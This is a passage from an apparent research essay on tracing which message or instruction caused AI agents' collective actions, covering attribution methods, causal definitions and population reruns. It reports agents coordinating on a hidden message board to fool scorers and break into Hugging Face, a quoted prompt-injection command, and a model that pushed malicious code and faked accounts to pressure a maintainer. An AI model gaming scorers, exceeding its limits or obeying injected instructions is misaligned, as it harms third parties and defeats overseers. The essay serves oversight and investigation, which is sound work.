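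The system then had a language model read the suspicious messages, cleared some of them and traced the rest back to the earliest in each branch. This produced four suspects, all three attackers and one honest agent. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case in which the system could read the agents' messages. Other work uses similar words for a different task. For example, *Multi-agent Systems for Misinformation Lifecycle* (2025) proposes using agents to trace the origin of documents from their publication dates, not to find which agent began a cascade.

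### Influence or a common cause

All these methods assume that the action spread from one agent to another. If the agents acted alike for some other reason, the formulas will still produce a top candidate, and the investigator will accuse an agent that influenced nobody.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain the difficulty with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Or they may have become friends because both love thrills, which would have made each of them jump anyway. Or the bridge may be collapsing. Holding Joey back would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey inspired him.

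Somebody who sees only the friendship and the jumps cannot tell these cases apart. Suppose Joey has no influence on Ian at all. Joey's jump is still a sign that he loves thrills. Since people tend to befriend others like themselves, it is also a sign that Ian does, and so that Ian is likely to jump. Shalizi and Thomas draw this as a chain:

$$Y_J(t-1) \leftarrow X_J \rightarrow A \leftarrow X_I \rightarrow Y_I(t)$$

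$Y$ is what each person does, $X$ is a hidden trait and $A$ is the friendship. The traits of two random people are unrelated, but those of friends are related, so anyone who studies only friends will find that one person's earlier behaviour predicts the other's later behaviour. Observing them for longer or adding a third friend to the data does not help.

Researchers had hoped to tell influence apart from shared traits by looking at one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait might seem to work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another. If the test worked, each direction should have come out stronger in about half the networks, but the direction that suggests influence came out stronger in about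 77% of them. An investigator should therefore be careful with the same argument about agents, for example that A must have influenced B because B read A's posts and A never read B's.

The agents in July had a hidden trait of this kind. An unsolvable task led many of them both to go to the board and to want to fool the scorer, so agents on the board would have been somewhat alike even if none of them had read anything there.

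They also shared their surroundings. Many of the July agents, for example, lost recent work in the same waves of sandbox resets. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this *environmental confounding*, meaning that people with ties to one another tend to be exposed to the same outside events.

Copies of one model with similar prompts are an especially hard case, because they are likely to have the same idea independently. Suppose that an agent which reads a suggestion follows it nine times in ten. If an agent that had not read it would do the same thing one time in a hundred, the act is 90 times likelier after reading, and so is strong evidence that the agent had read the suggestion. But if copies of a model that meet the same obstacle would do it half the time anyway, the ratio is

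$$0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8,$$

which is very weak evidence.

The wording of messages may not help much either. METR noticed that agents often understood posts that seemed far too short to make sense alone, such as the first request for help on the main board. METR suggests the agents may have had the missing context in common because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A few words can therefore prompt a detailed plan that the message doesn't contain, and two agents can produce the same plan without exchanging messages.

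Shalizi and Thomas show that the problem goes away if one can observe the traits that drive either the behaviour or the friendships. This is rarely possible with people, but it is much easier for an operator of AI agents, which has the model, prompts and tasks on file. The operator could compare the agents on the board with others that had the same model, task and amount of time but never found the board. If those agents also looked for Hugging Face credentials, a common cause would explain much of the search. METR's analysis doesn't provide this comparison because it covers only agents that used the board. An even better test would be to rerun an agent with and without the message.

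Outsiders have fewer options. Shalizi and Thomas outline one test, which splits the group at random into two halves, ignores who is linked to whom, and checks whether the past behaviour of one half helps to predict the behaviour of the other. Averaged over many splits, past behaviour should help only if the agents influence one another. They warn that the test may often miss real influence. It could also give a false positive if an outside event, such as a wave of resets, affected some agents before others.

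### Two inventions and a copy

Some agents on the July board invented mailboxes independently, and others copied the idea. A mailbox was a folder named after one agent, where other agents could leave messages for it.

The first clear example METR found dates from 21:13 on 9 July, when an agent called AIC71C created `zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET` and announced it on the board, saying that the main listing had become too long. No agent ever posted in this mailbox.

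Roughly five hours later, agent 23619E ran into the same problem and created `zzINBOX23619E`. METR believes 23619E came up with the idea independently. In its reasoning, 23619E considered asking others to post inside a folder, noted that this was not the existing convention, and thought it might introduce a new one. An agent knowingly copying AIC71C is unlikely to have reasoned this way. Both agents were also struggling with the same overcrowded board, which would explain why they had the same idea. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because AIC71C's announcement was on the board, and an agent might be influenced by a message it does not mention in its reasoning.

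About eight hours after 23619E's inbox appeared, somebody created `zzINBOX_H3BLOSC`. About seven minutes later, another agent inspected that inbox, reasoned that it would use this new convention and made `zzINBOX_CURR25167X`. The transcript shows what the agent read, when, and what it decided to do as a result. The new folder's name also follows the pattern of the one it had just seen. METR calls this the earliest clear case of an agent copying the idea that its search found.

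| Possible influence | Evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AIC71C on 23619E | 23619E thought of its inbox as a new convention | Separate invention |
| 23619E on 23619B, an agent probably working on the same task | 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox and had its own by 11 July | Probably copying |
| 23619E on H3BLOSC | Both used the word "INBOX", about eight hours apart | Unknown |
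| H3BLOSC on CURR25167X | CURR25167X inspected the inbox and reasoned about adopting the convention | Copying |

The shared word "INBOX" is weak evidence that H3BLOSC was copying, because instances of the same model may well choose the same word independently. AIC71C was first but seems to have influenced nobody. Somebody with only the folder names and dates would probably conclude that it had started the trend, because they would see a mailbox on 9 July and a growing number of inboxes on the 10th.

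## Finding which message moved an individual agent

An agent that has read fifty posts has fifty arrows pointing at it in the influence graph, and perhaps only one or two of them explain what it did next. The influence on CURR25167X was easy to identify because its reasoning mentioned the inbox it went on to copy. Other transcripts contain no such remark, so researchers have developed ways to measure how much each piece of text contributed to an action, which they call *attribution*.

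One action can have several sources. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, but the reservation number came from the customer's first request. In the boiler case, the bookkeeper's agent, C, could have got the idea of contacting the repair company from one post and the company's address from another. An investigator therefore has to decide which part of the action needs explaining.

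### Removing a message

The simplest method, called *leave-one-out*, deletes one message from the agent's history and checks whether the action becomes less likely. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying these along the recorded action gives the probability of the whole action. If $a$ is the action, $H$ the full history and $m_i$ the deleted message, the message's score is

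$$s_i = \log p(a \mid H) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus m_i).$$

A high score means that the agent would probably not have acted in this way without the message.

Outsiders often cannot get these probabilities from the company that runs the model. They can instead rerun the agent many times from the same point, with and without the message, and count how often it acts. This is slow when the effect is small. To tell a 90% chance from an 88% chance with reasonable confidence, they would need about 2,000 runs of each version.

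Removing a text can also exaggerate its importance. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that deleting the question disrupts a model's output whatever the other texts contain, so nearly all the importance may be attributed to the question. Removing an agent's task could have the same effect. Without the bookkeeper's request for accounting software, C would have had no reason to do anything, so that request could score highly even for an action unrelated to accounting.

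### Three posts with the same request

Leave-one-out can also miss the message that moved the agent. Suppose C read P7, which asked readers to request an urgent visit from the repair company, and then P9 and P12, in which other agents repeated P7's request. The table gives made-up probabilities that C contacts the company.

| Posts C can see | Probability that C acts | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 | – |
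| All but P7 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| All but P9 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| All but P12 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Any one alone | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.88 |

Without the three posts, C would almost certainly have left the company alone. Removing all three at once lowers the probability by 0.88. Removing any one while keeping the other two hardly changes it, and the three separate drops add up to only 0.04, so all three posts look unimportant when tested one by one.

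Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found the same effect in long documents that state a fact more than once. They had four models answer questions after hiding the place that a benchmark lists as the source, and again after hiding every place they had found. For each model, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed source was hidden but not when every known place was. Each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers to test, and none of the tests involved agents. Still, a busy message board probably contains at least as much repetition as an annual report.

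An investigator should therefore also remove messages in groups, starting with those that make the same request. Software can help find these messages. Yuan and colleagues used a program to detect copies, and hiding those copies closed 78% of the gap between hiding one place and hiding every copy they had labelled.

Removing the whole group also helps to rule out the possibility that the agent would have acted anyway. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that attributes an answer to the model's own knowledge if no single removal makes the answer less likely. Perfect copies could produce the same result, so the rule could misclassify repetition as prior knowledge. If C still contacted the company with all three posts gone, prior knowledge or some other text would be the better explanation, but in the example C almost never does.

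Another approach is to divide the credit among the messages using *Shapley values*. A message's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the probability over all the orders in which the messages could arrive. In the example, whichever post comes first raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.85, and each post comes first in a third of the orders. Each post therefore gets about 0.29, and the shares add up to 0.88. This treats the posts fairly, but it doesn't show which post C relied on. Yuan and colleagues point out that if two passages state the same fact, hiding one or both cannot reveal which one the model used.

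### Altering a message

Changing a detail in a message can reveal more than deleting the message. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested models that answer questions from supplied passages. They replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that gave the original value had relied on what it learned in training. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from training.

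To tell copies apart, an investigator could change the detail in only one of them. If the investigator changes the visit time in P7 to before noon, and C then asks the company to come before noon, C almost certainly used P7 in that rerun, though it might have relied on another post in the original run.

The change has to be believable. The largest model in the study kept the original date in 8.5% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. At a setting in between, about a quarter of the model's answers included both dates and an objection that the source seemed wrong.

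### Following the probability through a run

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay an agent's history to the model one piece at a time. After each piece $C_i$, they calculate how likely the agent's eventual action $a$ has become, and how much that piece added:

$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}.$$

They then score each sentence in the pieces with the largest gains by adding two figures: how much less likely the action becomes without the sentence, and how likely the action is with only that sentence, compared with the full history.

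In one test, a user asked an agent to read the latest email about a project. The email contained a command to ignore all previous instructions and send the user's address details to a stranger, and the agent did so. The method correctly picked out the email and the sentence in it that contained the false instruction.

Qian and colleagues built eight such runs, all using the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have driven each action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five marked it. The method's top sentence was correct 94% of the time. Leave-one-out scored 81%, as did ContextCite, which deletes random sets of sentences and fits a simple statistical model to the results. These percentages match 15/16 and 13/16, so the gap is probably just two cases. The test measured agreement with what people found plausible, which may differ from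 what drove the model.

The result depends on the order in which C reads the posts. If C reads P7, P9 and P12 in that order, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.85, then to 0.89 and 0.90, so P7 gets nearly all the credit. If C had read P12 first, nearly all the credit would have gone to P12. This suits an investigator who wants to know when the action became likely, but the method can easily miss an early message that takes effect later. For example, if a post told agents to wait for a signal, the signal would get much more credit than the post.

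### Asking another model to read the transcript

An investigator without access to the agent's model can give the transcript to another model and ask it what led to the action, as METR did with the July transcripts. To measure how well this works, Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 questions about agents' actions in simulated tasks such as customer service. The questions cover which policy an action rested on, where a value in it came from, how an earlier failure affected it, or what led to an unsafe action. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people checked them.

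Liu and colleagues also propose a method that uses small models anyone can download as stand-ins for the agent's model. The method compares the action with an alternative that leaves out the part being traced, and calculates how strongly each word of the history affects the stand-in's preference between the two. Words related to the question get extra weight. Three small models each rank the possible sources. If they disagree about the top one, a fourth model chooses among the leading candidates.

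| Method | Correct source found | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' small models | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6% | 36.9 |

The three larger models were not the newest available, so a current one might well do better. The times are only roughly comparable, because the small models ran on the researchers' hardware and the others ran on hardware belonging to their vendors.

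Liu and colleagues' method needs three passes through each small model. On the same models, leave-one-out, ContextCite and Qian and colleagues' tracking step needed 41 to 64 on average. Liu and colleagues' method usually ranked the sources better too, but with one of the three models, leave-one-out put the right source first more often (45% against 38%). The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because the older ones do not take the question into account.

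Accuracy varied widely by type of question. Liu and colleagues' system found the source of unsafe actions 95% of the time, compared with 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found the origin of a value only 37% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude. In 73% of these errors, the system chose a later repetition of the value. For example, one agent had looked up a customer's ZIP code, and the system named a step where the agent reused the code instead of the step where it first appeared. On a message board, the same mistake would lead an investigator to blame an agent that had only passed an instruction on.

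### Finding the step that made a team fail

Engineers have a similar problem when a team of agents fails at a task and they want to know which agent went wrong, and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems. Each label marks the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labelling, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

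Language models did poorly at first. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models found the step in 43% to 52% of short logs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long logs, which average 29. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs but the right step in only 36%. The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test set of 28 logs. If that is the size, the best and worst models at finding the step were only four logs apart.

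A model's internal activity may also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Zheng and colleagues used labelled logs to train a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Qwen model. The classifier found the step in 48% of short logs, while asking the same model directly found it in at most 14%. Specialised software can also be faster. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports better step accuracy than methods that ask a language model, in 79% less time than the fastest of them.

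A model that reads a log can only estimate what correcting a step would have done, while other methods make the correction and test it. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced suspect steps with corrected ones and repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%). But they executed the new version only for programming tasks, and for other tasks a model predicted the result. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the step was at fault, because a good enough correction to one step may make up for an error in another.

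*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that restores an agent's history up to a given step, then has the agent decide again, without correction, and continue from there. The software repeats this many times to measure how often the bad outcome occurs. Redoing an early, harmless step can also change the outcome, because the agent then remakes all its later decisions too. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference.

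Suppose an agent reads a malicious message, decides to give a refund and then pays it. Rerunning the payment step doesn't change the outcome, because the agent has already decided. Under the rule, the investigator therefore focuses on the decision, and can remove or alter what the agent had read by that point. Shah checked the method on artificial cases with known answers, and his demonstrations used simulated tools. Rerunning a real agent would need a safe copy of its environment, because otherwise it might pay the refund again.

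Reruns also require many model calls. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) note that the total is the number of events, times the number of changes tried on each, times the number of repeats. For 1,000 events, two changes and 20 repeats, that is 40,000 calls. They trained a program to predict which events would matter, and its top five included 93% of those that reruns ranked highest. But those reruns removed one event at a time, so the program could also miss a set of redundant messages.

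### Mistakes and followed instructions

High accuracy on these benchmarks would not show that a method can find an instruction. When a task fails, an investigator can look for the mistake that led to the wrong result, but an agent that follows a harmful instruction may make no mistakes. C read a post, found the company and sent a polite request, which arrived. A search for errors would probably find nothing wrong with any of these steps. Finding the instruction requires changing what the agent read and letting it respond, whereas finding an error involves replacing the agent's own step with a better one.

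*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a more relevant test. Its 1,351 runs include refusals, unsafe actions and tasks that agents carried out as instructed, and each run has one labelled main cause. The table shows how often two methods ranked that cause first.

| What the agent did | Tracking the probability | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 62% | 37% |
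| Took an unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refused | 15% | 70% |
| All runs | 37% | 54% |

Even the figures for tasks carried out as instructed overstate how well the methods work. In 117 of those 409 runs, the user's instruction came immediately before the action and there was almost nothing else to choose from, so both methods scored 100%. In the other 292, tracking found the cause 47% of the time and leave-one-out only 12%. One likely reason is that agents restate their task in their own notes, which makes the original instruction redundant. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out's score also fell, from 85% when the cause came immediately before the action to 37% when it came earlier.

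These scores depend on labels that a language model helped write, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have other plausible explanations. Even so, an investigator tracing a followed instruction over many steps should not rely on either method alone.

### Asking the agent why it acted

Asking the agent would take much less effort, but an agent questioned afterwards has little evidence beyond the transcript, which the investigator can read too. PHASEONE10841 failed to recognise its own part in starting the July board even while it was still running.

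Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared agents' statements about responsibility with their behaviour. They had 800 agents play a game in pairs, choosing among nine places to look for food. Places with larger rewards carried a higher risk of predator attack. Each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result. Each agent then said how much of the credit or blame was its own. The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

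Both people and agents tended to claim more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who gave more weight to their partner when choosing showed less of this bias, with a correlation of −0.25. Among agents the correlation was −0.15, but it shrank to −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, once the researchers accounted for the distance between the partners. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents' statements were largely unrelated to how they compromised, and caution against relying on such reports for oversight.

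This is only indirect evidence about messages. The study used one model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the agents set attitudes to risk, and asked them to divide responsibility, not to name what had prompted a choice. Abbas and colleagues studied citations, which are more relevant because a citation is in effect a statement about where an answer came from. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the answers that came from training, about the same share as for answers that came from the passages. The researchers had replaced the original value everywhere, so the cited passage could not have been its source.

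Reasoning that an agent wrote before acting is better evidence than an explanation it gives later, because the agent had that reasoning in its context when it acted. The reasoning may still leave out a message that influenced the action.

An investigator can treat an agent's explanation as a lead and test it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compares the input that a model names as the basis for its answer with the input that reproduces the answer on its own. If C names P7, the investigator can rerun C with P7 as the only post. In the example, C would contact the company 85% of the time, which fits its explanation. But it would do the same with P9 alone or P12 alone, so the test cannot confirm that P7 moved it.

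## Testing whether the instruction caused the collective action

Even if an investigator proved that post P7 prompted the bookkeeper's agent to act, the tenant's instruction might not have caused the crash. The repair company's booking system could have failed that night anyway, for instance if other tenants' agents were posting similar requests. The investigator therefore has to consider the group as a whole, usually starting with the *but-for test*. The instruction is a but-for cause if the collective action would not have happened without it.

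### Where the but-for test goes wrong

The main message board in July opened when PHASEONE10841 posted its request for ideas, and agents later organised the attack on Hugging Face there. They might have attacked even without this message, because agents had already been using a smaller board elsewhere in the package store for about five hours and might have gathered on that one instead. METR quotes two messages from the smaller board about working out the flags without solving the tasks, but does not know whether agents wrote them before or after the main board opened.

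Other evidence suggests that a different board would have taken the main board's place. Several researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this behavior. But the smaller board stayed small despite its head start, while the main board filled up within hours. The main board may have been easier to find, in which case removing the opening message could have delayed or prevented the attack, though nobody has tested this.

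Whether the opening message was a but-for cause also depends on how one describes the outcome. Without the message, agents might well still have broken into Hugging Face in July. They probably would not have done so on 11 July, starting with 38148c, because different agents would have met at different times. If the description is detailed enough, almost anything becomes a but-for cause, including a reset of one agent's sandbox, so it is best to describe the outcome by the harm it did.

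Many but-for causes are not instructions. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run. If they had stopped it and closed off the store, the July attack might not have happened. Their decision is a plausible but-for cause, but it cannot be the originating instruction because it gave no agent a goal.

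### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Suppose the tenant's neighbour also tells his agent to get the boiler repaired, and both agents post on the forum. The tenant's agent posts first, so the forum hides the neighbour's post as a duplicate, which it would otherwise have shown. Forty agents respond to the tenant's post and the booking system fails. This is a case of *pre-emption*, because the tenant's instruction caused the failure, but the neighbour's would have caused it if the tenant's had not.

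Now suppose the forum shows both posts, and each draws enough agents to bring down the booking system without the other. This is *overdetermination*, in which two causes both operate and either would have been enough.

Under the but-for test, neither person caused the crash in either case, because if either the tenant or the neighbour had given no instruction, the other's would still have led to it. Yet the crash plainly came from agents responding to the posts. The influence graph can help in the pre-emption case, where no arrow leads from the neighbour's hidden post to the crash. But an arrow doesn't prove causation, so the investigator needs a better test.

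### Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual cause* that deals with both problems. They published a widely used version in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. To apply it, one describes the case with variables and with equations that show how each variable depends on the others. For the July boards, five variables are enough, each equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

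- $F$: PHASEONE10841 posts the opening message.
- $M$: agents gather in large numbers on the main board.
- $S$: the smaller board is open.
- $G$: agents gather in large numbers on the smaller board.
- $H$: agents attack Hugging Face.

If the smaller board would have filled the gap, the equations are

$$M = F, \qquad G = S \times (1 - M), \qquad H = \max(M, G).$$

Agents gather on the main board if somebody opens it. They gather on the smaller board only if it is open and the main board is not attracting them. A large gathering on either board leads to an attack. In the actual case, $F$, $M$, $S$ and $H$ were all 1, and $G$ was 0.

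Under the 2015 version, the opening message is an actual cause of the attack if it meets three conditions:

1. The message and the attack both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds them at the values they actually had, removing the message also removes the attack.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause would meet the first two conditions alone.

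The opening message meets the first condition. It fails the but-for test, because when $F$ is set to 0, $M$ becomes 0, $G$ becomes 1 and the attack still happens. But the definition allows $G$ to be held at its actual value of 0, since agents did not gather on the smaller board. With both $F$ and $G$ at 0, there is no attack, so the message meets the second condition. It also meets the third, because a single event has no smaller parts.

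The smaller board does not qualify as a cause. If we set $S$ to 0, agents still gather on the main board and attack, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The definition therefore correctly distinguishes the actual cause from the backup.

In the overdetermined boiler case, neither instruction alone meets the second condition, because removing it leaves the other person's post up and the crash still happens. Removing both prevents the crash, so the pair is the cause and each instruction is part of it. The 2005 version also lets the investigator hold some variables at values they did not have, which makes each instruction a cause by itself. Under either version, the investigator would report both instructions instead of clearing both people.

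The definition is only as reliable as the equations. If the equations instead set $G = 0$ whatever happens, so that the smaller board would have stayed small, the opening message is an ordinary but-for cause. The best way to choose between the two sets of equations is to find out what the agents would have done.

### Running the population again

To test whether the instruction caused the collective action, the investigator restores every agent and shared channel to its state just before the instruction, then reruns the whole population many times with the instruction and many times without it. Unlike rerunning one agent with a message removed, this lets the other agents respond to the change. If a smaller board would have grown in place of the main one, it can grow in the rerun. A third set of runs, with the instruction removed and the smaller board kept quiet, would test Halpern and Pearl's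 second condition.

The investigator also has to decide what to replace the instruction with. If the tenant's agent gets no task, it will do nothing. If it gets the instruction "Get my boiler repaired this week, but contact only the repair company", the rerun tests the narrower question of whether leaving out that limit led to the crash. The second comparison is often more useful to someone who wants to know what the tenant should have done differently.

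Suppose the collective action occurs in 18 of 20 runs with the instruction and in 6 of 20 without it. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the action would not have happened without the instruction, given that the instruction was present and the action did happen. To calculate it, imagine that one could play each run twice with the same luck, once with the instruction and once without. Every run would then belong in one of four groups:

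| | Action occurs without the instruction | No action without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Action occurs with the instruction** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **No action with the instruction** | $c$ | $d$ |

The runs show that $a + b = 0.9$ and $a + c = 0.3$. The probability of necessity is $b/(a+b)$. Since $a$ can be at most 0.3, $b$ must be at least 0.6, so

$$PN \ge \frac{0.9 - 0.3}{0.9} \approx 0.67.$$

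Only 10% of runs with the instruction lacked the action, so $c$ is at most 0.1, $a$ is at least 0.2 and $b$ is at most 0.7. The upper limit on the probability is therefore $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved in 2000 that data of this kind cannot narrow the range further without more assumptions. If we assume that the instruction never prevents an action that would otherwise have occurred, $c$ is zero and the probability is 0.67.

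This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and differ systematically only in the instruction, and that the reruns behave like the original, with the same models, tools and outside events. It gives an average over all runs in which the action followed the instruction. The transcripts of the real case may contain better information, for instance that another agent had already begun the same plan.

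Twenty runs of each version is also a small sample. The ratio of the two rates, $0.3/0.9$, has an approximate 95% range of

$$\exp\left(\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.9} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}-\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{18}-\tfrac{1}{20}}\right),$$

or 0.17 to 0.66. Subtracting from 1 gives a range of 0.34 to 0.83 for the lower limit on the probability of necessity. So 40 runs in total would not be enough to say with confidence that the instruction was more likely than not to have been necessary. If the two rates stayed the same, that would take about 60 runs of each version.

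### Why reruns are hard to do

A few reruns can mislead, because agents behave differently each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, an unchanged rerun would have a 79% chance of avoiding this behaviour, and five reruns in a row would all avoid it about 31% of the time. Somebody who removed an instruction and then saw five reruns without the behaviour could wrongly conclude that the instruction had caused it.

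Investigators often cannot recreate the original surroundings. In the worst of these runs, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody should repeat that on a real maintainer, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated copies of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In these copies, the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, which had not been true in the original test.

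An agent that attacks because it thinks nobody is real might behave better towards people it knows are real, so a simulated rerun could exaggerate the danger. This problem is smaller than usual here because the model reasoned the same way during the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

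To rerun the July attack, OpenAI would have to rebuild the package store, which it has removed from its research environment, and make a stand-in for Hugging Face with the same weaknesses. It would also need the internal research model that nearly all the agents in the attack ran on. METR could not query that model even during its investigation. OpenAI stopped running the model and its derivatives on 25 July and moved the copies it found into restricted storage, so a rerun is still possible in principle, but only OpenAI could do it. Outsiders could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which the other agents ran on, but it may be more or less likely than the research model to join an attack.

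This test would take a very large amount of compute. Running both versions sixty times each, with the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board, would mean about 144,000 agent runs, some of them lasting days. That total leaves out the many agents that never found the board but might have found it in a rerun.

OpenAI has made one smaller comparison, using a test it built after the incident to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and usual surrounding software. A hundredfold drop would put the probability of necessity at 0.99 or more, so an attempt made under the test conditions would almost certainly not have happened under ChatGPT's. This is strong evidence that the test setup mattered, but the comparison changed the instructions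 and the software together, so it cannot show which was responsible. It also counts attempts by individual models, and the rate of collective attacks could fall by much more or much less.

### Which agents carried the effect

Reruns can show that an instruction mattered without showing how its effect reached the outcome. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure how much of an action's effect passes through particular agents. Their method compares three versions of events, which in the boiler case would be:

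- **Actual:** the post goes up and the agents respond.
- **Changed:** there is no post, and every agent acts accordingly.
- **Mixed:** the post goes up, but the agents under study act as they would have in the changed version, while all the others do what they actually did.

The effect that passes through the agents under study is the difference between the mixed outcome and the actual one. Suppose 40 agents send 1,000 requests, 900 of them from the bookkeeper's agent, C, and the booking system fails above 500. If C acts as if there had been no post, the company receives only 100 requests and the system keeps working, so the whole effect passes through C. If instead the other 39 agents act as if there had been no post, C still sends 900 requests and the system fails, so no effect passes through them.

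*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends this to the whole effect of an action. In one simulated example, a clinician and an AI assistant together treat a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of using a ventilator, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

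Some of that improvement comes from what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and the rest comes from the change in the patient's condition. Let $Y_0$ be the actual chance of success (zero, since the treatment failed), $Y_1$ the chance after the different decision, and $Y_m$ the chance in a mixed version where the original decision stands but both doctors later act as if it had been different. The main theorem amounts to

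$$Y_1 - Y_0 = (Y_m - Y_0) + (Y_1 - Y_m).$$

In the example, this is $0.82 = 0.374 + 0.446$. About 46% of the effect passes through the two doctors' later decisions and 54% through the patient's condition.

The equation adds and subtracts the same quantity, which ensures that the two parts sum to the total. A more obvious approach is to measure the second part separately, by changing the decision at step 10 and keeping all later decisions as they were, but Triantafyllou and colleagues found a case in which the two parts then do not sum to the total. That can happen when changes matter only in combination, for instance if a drug helps only when the doctor later adjusts the dose.

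They then divide the agents' part among individual agents with Shapley values, the averaging method that can also divide credit among messages. They prove that only this method meets a list of reasonable requirements, including that the shares add up to the total. Calculating the shares exactly would be impractical for large groups, since 40 agents have about a trillion possible subsets to compare. Investigators would have to estimate the shares from a sample of subsets.

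The method needs a model of how each agent chooses its actions and how those actions change the world. It also needs assumptions that nobody can check by observation, because two models can fit all the data and still give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. One assumption is that the chance factors behind different events are independent. A wave of sandbox resets that hits hundreds of agents at once would violate this assumption unless the model included the wave.

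The other main assumption, *noise monotonicity*, is roughly that luck works in a consistent direction. For example, a patient lucky enough to recover under the worse of two treatments would also have recovered under the better one. The assumption would make $c$ zero in the table of reruns above. It is plausible for many medicines but less so for agents, because an instruction that makes an attack more likely on average could still distract the one agent that would otherwise have started it.

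Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the 2024 method on the sepsis simulator and on a grid game in which a language model directs two other agents. Neither has anything like the July board's free text, long memories or number of agents. For now, the method is more useful for framing the question precisely than for analysing a real incident.

### Predicting the group from one agent

Reruns would take far less computation if an investigator could test one agent and calculate from the results what the population would do. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tried this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using networks of 1,000 agents that all ran on mistral:7b, a small open model. Some agents began by sharing a political post. The program told each of the others how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and asked whether it would share the post too. The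 program asked again whenever that number rose.

To predict the outcome, they first questioned single agents. They measured the probability $f(m,k)$ that an agent shares the post when $m$ of the $k$ accounts it follows have done so, asking 200 times for each combination. An agent that ends up with $m$ sharing contacts has had $m$ chances to share, so the probability that it has shared by then is

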